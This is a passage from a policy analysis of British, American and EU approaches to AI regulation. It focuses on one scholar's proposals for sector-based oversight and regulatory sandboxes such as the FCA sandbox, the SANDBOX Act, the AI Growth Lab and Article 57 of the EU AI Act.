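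### Sectors without a strong regulator

The British approach assumes that a capable regulator exists wherever people use AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute found large regulatory gaps in recruitment, policing, education, retail and the government's administration of benefits and tax. Many of these uses fall only under general data protection and equality laws, and the two bodies that enforce those laws have very broad remits relative to their resources. Regulators also have different powers. A regulator may need to see an AI system's code and data to audit it, but education regulators, for example, cannot compel organisations to publish data.

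Open Rights Group had raised a more basic objection in 2022, arguing that regulators need a statutory footing to enforce anything. It cited American privacy law as a warning. The United States regulates privacy sector by sector, which the group said had produced an incoherent patchwork that soon became obsolete. The comparison is awkward for Nabil because he recommends a sector-based system for AI in the United States. His proposal partly answers the objection, since he wants Congress to set common principles and oversee how regulators apply them. The group was also writing before the UK government had added the central functions.

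Roberts and colleagues viewed the sector approach more favourably because they thought regulators could adapt to new uses of AI without waiting for a new statute. They cited national guidance on police use of live facial recognition as an example. But they noted that guidance protects people only as well as the law it is based on, and that the equality regulator published no AI guidance between 2018 and 2021. The sector approach had therefore worked unevenly even before the white paper.

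Nabil's central risk body could find many of these gaps, but closing them takes powers and money. In 2025 he acknowledged a "mismatch in technological expertise" between regulators and companies. He proposes expert groups and closer work with business, but not larger budgets. The British government asked 14 bodies to publish their plans for AI, and its £10 million, split equally, would have given each only about £700,000.

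### General-purpose models

The same model can answer customers' questions for a shop, summarise patients' records for a hospital and sort job applications for an employer. A fault in it can therefore cause harm in several sectors at once, while each regulator sees only what happens in its own.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology illustrated the problem in February 2024 with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd. The firm buys a British recruitment tool built on a foreign company's model. Biased employment data shaped the model, and the tool unfairly rejects a well-qualified applicant. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable, although it knows least about the cause and is least able to fix it. The department concluded that general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any regulator's remit.

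Nabil did not answer the consultation's questions on such models. He "somewhat" agreed that existing law would allocate responsibility fairly along the supply chain, and left the question of how to improve that allocation blank. His principle that governments should regulate uses rather than the technology makes it hard to justify special rules for developers. Under his American loop, Congress could still adopt such rules on the central body's advice, but he does not discuss this.

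### Superintelligence

Nabil gave no source for his 2023 claim that superintelligent AI was "at least several decades away", although he cited news coverage of the fears he called "overhyped". When he dropped the passage in 2025, he gave no new estimate.

Some forecasters now expect such systems much sooner. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, reported that all the update's authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's "'I was seriously wrong'" (November 2026).

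These dates could be wrong, and the AI Futures Project had changed its forecast sharply. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. But a government can plan for the possibility without accepting the forecasts. The UK government had already included existential risk from artificial general intelligence in its central risk function, as an example of an unlikely event with a very large impact. Nabil borrowed that function for his American design but expected it to calm such fears rather than investigate them. If the forecasts are even roughly right, his loop may also be too slow, because the technology could arrive before Congress passes a law.

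### What Britain did from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the principles voluntary and said it would keep the statutory duty under review. It set up a team to monitor risks across the economy, promised a steering committee of officials and regulators, and began to review gaps in regulators' powers. It neither created a body that could overrule conflicting guidance nor added innovation to the principles.

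The department also argued that developers of the most capable general-purpose models would eventually need binding rules. It suggested identifying those models by the computing power used to train them and by tests of their capabilities. It wanted to be confident before legislating that voluntary measures and existing powers were not enough, and that new rules would reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation or competition. This was a significant exception to the policy of regulating uses rather than technology. Nabil's 2025 submission still relies on the white paper and does not mention the change.

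Britain had by then created a specialist body for these models. The £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, announced in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November. Sanchez-Graells (2023), a legal scholar, observed in the week the consultation closed that the biggest developments in British AI regulation were taking place outside the existing regulators. The institute tests advanced models before and after release. Companies give it access voluntarily, and the department described it as "not a regulator". If it finds a dangerous capability, it can raise the matter with the developer and alert the government, but it cannot block the model. Like Nabil's central risk body, it has expertise and can advise but cannot compel anyone to act. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons.

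Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. Ashurst reported in March 2025 that changes to the law were "still awaited", and Centre Think Tank still described the system as non-statutory that November. City AM reported in 2026 that ministers had resisted closer alignment with the EU's AI Act, which suggests that they wanted to keep a looser system. They could do that and still pass a narrow law for the most powerful models.

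## Testing AI products under supervision

Nabil's feedback loop works only if regulators find out where existing rules fail. He wants them to learn this mainly from regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The FCA opened the first sandbox for financial technology in May 2016. Nabil reports in his 2024 law review article that more than 50 jurisdictions have since set up sandboxes, in fields from insurance to automated vehicles.

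### From an application to a changed rule

The company with the AI investment adviser could apply to the FCA's sandbox. It would explain what is new about its app and which rules it finds unclear or cannot meet. If the FCA admitted it, the two would agree on how many customers could take part, how long the test would last, and what would happen if the advice went wrong. During the test, the company might get guidance, faster registration or a waiver of a particular rule.

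Suppose a rule requires a long written report on why each investment suits the customer, and a company wants its app to explain this in a short conversation instead. The FCA could waive the rule for a thousand customers for a year, then check whether they understood the risks as well as people who had received the report. If they did, the FCA could change the rule for every firm. Otherwise, the company would have to write the reports or withdraw the app. Nabil cares most about changing the rule, because that would also help competitors that didn't receive the waiver.

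A regulator can often waive its own rules, but it needs Parliament's permission to set aside an act of Parliament. When the FCA and the Bank of England announced a sandbox for digital securities in December 2023, they relied on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. A country without a general AI law may therefore still need legislation to test some changes.

Sandboxes matter more to the British approach than to the EU's because British regulators have no list of high-risk uses and must find out which uses are dangerous and which rules get in the way. Nabil thinks sandboxes can help common-law countries see where they need a new statute, so that they can fill gaps one at a time. He told the British government in 2023 that the importance of each principle varies by field. Fairness, for example, is much more important when police use AI than when a music streaming service does. He recommended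 several sectoral sandboxes to help regulators understand such differences.

Sandboxes are voluntary, and a company with a harmful product has little reason to seek a regulator's supervision. A short test with few customers can also miss rare harms. Sandboxes are therefore better for finding rules that are too strict than for finding dangers that no rule covers, so regulators would still need complaints, inspections and incident reports.

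### Four possible designs

In the white paper, the UK government described four kinds of AI sandbox and asked how much each would support innovation. Nabil rated them as follows.

| Model | How it would work | Nabil's rating |
|---|---|---|
| One sector, one regulator | A single regulator helps firms in one industry | Somewhat support innovation |
| Several sectors, one regulator | A regulator whose powers extend across industries helps firms in all of them | Somewhat prevent innovation |
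| One sector, several regulators | Firms in one industry deal with all the regulators they need | Somewhat support innovation |
| Several sectors, several regulators | Firms from any participating industry deal with all the regulators they need | Strongly support innovation |

Nabil gave no reasons for these ratings, but his 2024 article suggests that he marked down the second model because a data protection or AI regulator running a sandbox for the whole economy is unlikely to know enough about fields such as nuclear energy or medicine. Such a regulator could still help firms with its own area of law. The French data protection authority, for instance, runs a sandbox in which it helps firms comply with data protection law without waiving any rules. The rating "somewhat prevent innovation" therefore seems too harsh, unless such a sandbox replaces a better one.

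The government planned to pilot a sandbox for one industry with several regulators, and to add more industries later. It would have started with a model Nabil thought only somewhat useful and moved towards the one he preferred. Starting small makes sense, since regulators could learn to work together before taking on products from every industry. The government wanted a sector with heavy investment in AI, demand for a sandbox and regulators keen to collaborate. Nabil did little to narrow the choice, because he listed ten fields that would benefit most, including finance, education, healthcare and the public sector.

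In 2024, Nabil called the government's plan a "helpful starting point" but asked how the regulators would coordinate. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum was already piloting a version of the fourth model, but a sandbox for self-driving cars would also need to involve the transport department. He left open whether informal cooperation would be enough or whether Parliament should give the arrangement a legal basis.

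### General and sector-specific sandboxes

By 2024 Nabil wanted countries to have both a general AI sandbox and several specialised ones. A general sandbox suits the many AI products that fall under more than one regulator. But its places are limited, and if they are spread across many industries, it might admit only one or two medical products, too few for a regulator to learn what rules such products need.

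Nabil's example of specialisation is the Swiss canton of Zurich, which has run sandbox projects on automated grading in standardised tests and on virtual reality in language teaching. The grading project is relevant to his complaint that the EU treats online language tests as high-risk. Neither Nabil nor the EU's legislators can know in advance whether such a system marks some students down unfairly, but a regulator could find out by testing it with different groups of students.

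Nabil recommended the same combination to the Trump administration in March 2025. But that October he called for several sector-specific sandboxes "instead of" a centralised one, and his list of five reforms did not include a general sandbox. He suggested that the Food and Drug Administration could run a sandbox for medical devices, alone or with other regulators, while a finance sandbox would need several regulators. In 2023 he had rated both models as only somewhat helpful. The change may be due more to the bill he was criticising than to new evidence, since the White House would run the bill's central sandbox.

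### Reciprocal sandboxes

In his 2023 evidence, Nabil also asked Britain to create a "joint reciprocal sandbox" with the United States and the EU. A company admitted in Britain could offer its product in the partner countries too, and foreign companies could do the same in Britain. He hoped this would attract foreign start-ups, which could reach several markets through one programme. He also proposed an innovation hub to explain the rules to applicants, and groups of outside experts to advise on transatlantic cooperation.

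The proposal would be hard to carry out because the partner country's regulator would have to accept a company that someone else had vetted and decide which of its own rules to relax. A British investment adviser entering the United States could face several regulators, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nabil takes this example from Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, and uses it to explain why federal sandboxes have struggled. It also explains why the FCA would have no obvious American partner.

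When Nabil made the proposal, the United States also had little to offer in return. The CFPB had let its main sandbox expire in September 2022 and didn't say it would take applications again until early 2025. In October 2025, Nabil recommended a simpler first step, which is to let foreign companies apply to American sandboxes. That requires no agreement between governments, but each company would still have to apply separately in every country.

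### What participant numbers can show

The white paper credited the FCA's sandbox with advising more than 800 companies and helping them reach the market about 40% faster. Nabil quotes these figures in his 2024 article but puts the number of participants at 150. The larger number probably includes firms that received advice without testing a product. The 40% figure is weak evidence that the sandbox sped up their launches, since a regulator that selects promising, well-prepared firms should expect them to launch sooner anyway.

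Most of Nabil's own figures come from his 2022 study for CEI, for which he stopped collecting data in November 2021.

| Sandbox | Firms admitted |
|---|---|
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority, finance | 223 |
| FCA, finance | 150 |
| South Korea, finance | 118 |
| Utah, legal services | 31 |
| Hawaii, digital currency | 16 |
| Arizona, finance | 11 |
| West Virginia, finance | 1 |

No other American state had admitted any firms to its fintech sandbox. A likely reason is that a state can waive only its own rules, and a financial firm must still obey federal law. Market size does not explain the lack of firms, because Hong Kong has about as many people as Arizona.

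Nabil warns against relying too heavily on counts of sandboxes and participating firms. A regulator may learn more from a few well-chosen firms than from many, and a large number of sandboxes shows only that governments are interested in them. He thinks very low numbers are more informative, since nobody learns anything from a sandbox with no participants. The counts also don't show whether customers were better off, the products survived or the regulator changed a rule. In 2023 he suggested econometric studies of the British framework's effects on consumer welfare, trust and innovation, though he admitted that isolating those effects would be difficult.

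Utah's Supreme Court opened its legal sandbox in August 2020, and 51 organisations had taken part by late 2023. Nabil attributes its success to clear eligibility rules, broad access and sustained contact with the regulator. But Utah also offered an unusually valuable exemption, which let companies owned by non-lawyers sell legal services that American states generally reserve for lawyers. Firms may have applied because of this exemption rather than the quality of the programme. If so, better administration alone would not attract enough firms to an AI sandbox that offers only advice.

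### Allen's criticism and the SANDBOX Act

Allen concluded in 2025 that a decade of sandboxes had produced little evidence of success. This does not prove that they failed, because governments may not have measured the results. But the shortage of evidence is a serious problem for Nabil, who wants sandboxes to supply the evidence for other policies. The decade also includes the FCA's programme, which he treats as a model.

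Nabil's fullest advice on how to design a sandbox is in *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes* (2025), which he published on 15 October 2025. It is a critique of the SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz had introduced the month before. The bill would let the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy waive federal rules for AI companies. Nabil supported the idea of a federal sandbox but objected to almost every part of the design:

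- **Purpose:** the bill defines success mainly as jobs and growth, while he wants regulators to learn which rules to change.
- **Control:** the White House office has no enforcement powers and little specialist knowledge, yet its director could overrule the regulators on appeal.
- **Waivers:** companies could escape almost any rule for up to twelve years. He would allow a waiver only if a rule seriously impedes a test, and would normally limit tests to one or two years.
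- **Selection:** the bill has no clear criteria for admission, which could favour companies with political connections.
- **Results:** annual reports to Congress and joint resolutions are too slow a way to turn lessons into better rules.

Several of these objections reflect a concern about competition. A company that is exempt from a rule for twelve years has lower costs than a rival outside the sandbox, and an incentive to oppose extending the exemption to others. A short waiver limits this advantage and fits existing practice. Nabil cites Allen's finding that most fintech sandboxes limit tests to between six months and two years. Even two years may be long for AI, because a developer could replace the underlying model several times before the test ends.

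The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later attacked the bill in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, calling it an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Nabil shares the concern about broad waivers but wants regulators to drop rules that prove unnecessary in tests.

Nabil's proposed reforms address only part of Allen's criticism. Regular evaluations and public reports would make it easier to tell whether a new sandbox works, and a duty to review the results could keep regulators from ignoring them. But he gives no example of an AI sandbox that led to a better rule for a whole industry. His view that better-designed sandboxes would produce better results is plausible, and future sandboxes could test it.

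He also became stricter about what counts as a sandbox. In 2024 he described two CFPB programmes as reportedly the only federal sandboxes. In 2025 he wrote that they lacked the defining features of a sandbox, because the agency used them to reassure individual companies rather than to improve its rules.

### Britain's AI Growth Lab

Six days after Nabil's paper, the British government proposed a sandbox with a similar purpose to the American one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026, suggested "targeted regulatory modifications" for AI products that existing rules hold back. According to the law firm Wiggin, the department wanted to prevent some protections from being waived, including consumer, safety and workers' protections, fundamental rights and intellectual property. The British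 proposal was more careful on this point than the bill Nabil criticised, which relies heavily on telling consumers about the risks.

The department asked whether the government should run one central lab or regulators should run several, with a lead regulator for each. Nabil's objections to White House control support the second option. In its response, *What the AI Growth Lab gets right*, the Royal Statistical Society welcomed the lab but thought the biggest obstacles to using AI were a lack of skills and poorly prepared data, which waivers cannot fix.

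The UK government launched a more modest scheme on 8 June 2026. *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* announced a lab that helps companies understand existing rules but does not relax any of them. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, the Legal Services Board and the ICO take part. The lab therefore follows the design that the white paper chose for its pilot more than three years earlier, and it covers a sector on Nabil's list of ten.

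The lab opened for applications on 3 August, according to the UK government's guidance for applicants, *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026). The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services* lists 27 September as the deadline for companies. The Legal Services Board said that after the tests, it and the regulators it oversees would consider "what regulatory changes, if any" were needed. This plan includes the step Nabil wants, but without a deadline or a duty to act. On 20 November the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, in *Юрфірмам допоможуть перейти на штучний інтелект за державні кошти у Британії* (2026), reported that the British government had promised to publish the first results within weeks.

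The government has not dropped the larger plan. In a parliamentary answer of 5 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), junior minister Kanishka Narayan still described the Growth Lab as a way to test products in live markets and reform rules. A planned Regulating for Growth Bill would provide the necessary powers. According to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), the bill would let the authorities suspend or modify laws for supervised trials and quickly make successful changes permanent. In September the government promised that the powers would be ready to use in 2027, as HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) records.

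The bill would remove a real obstacle for the medicines regulator. The government notes that the regulator's existing schemes for new treatments operate within current law, which limits how far it can support novel products. The bill would also provide a way to turn a test into a general rule, which Nabil found missing from the American bill. But a fast route gives Parliament less time to examine a change, and a trial that looks successful after a year may have missed harms that take longer to appear. Ministers would need to define success in advance and publish the results.

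The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has continued with specialised sandboxes. It announced its AI Airlock for medical products in 2023 and added one for digital mental health tools on 23 November 2026, according to its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). Both fit Nabil's advice to have regulators who know the field run sandboxes.

### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

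The EU uses sandboxes too, even though it has a comprehensive AI law. The Commission's 2021 draft encouraged member states to create them, but Article 57 of the final Act requires every member state to set up at least one national AI sandbox or join an existing one. Companies that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are safe from fines under the Act, but they remain liable for damage they cause.

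Spain announced a sandbox in June 2022 and gave it a legal basis in November 2023, before the EU's AI Act was final. Companies could use it to try out the Act's planned requirements for high-risk systems. The Spanish government wanted to use the results to write practical guidance, especially for small firms. Spain's sandbox helped companies prepare for upcoming rules, whereas a British sandbox helps regulators decide whether they need a new rule.

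Nabil called the final version of the EU's sandbox policy "a step in the right direction" and praised its emphasis on learning, but he worried that national sandboxes would differ too much and that the EU lacked good ways to use their findings. He also accepted that sandboxes could help the EU find and correct mistakes in the AI Act. Sandboxes are therefore a weaker argument for the British approach than he sometimes suggests, because a country can pass a detailed law and still use them to improve it.

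Learning of this kind creates uncertainty for companies. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation" and argues that this makes the rules less stable. Britain's plan to turn successful trials quickly into permanent law could cause the same problem for companies there.
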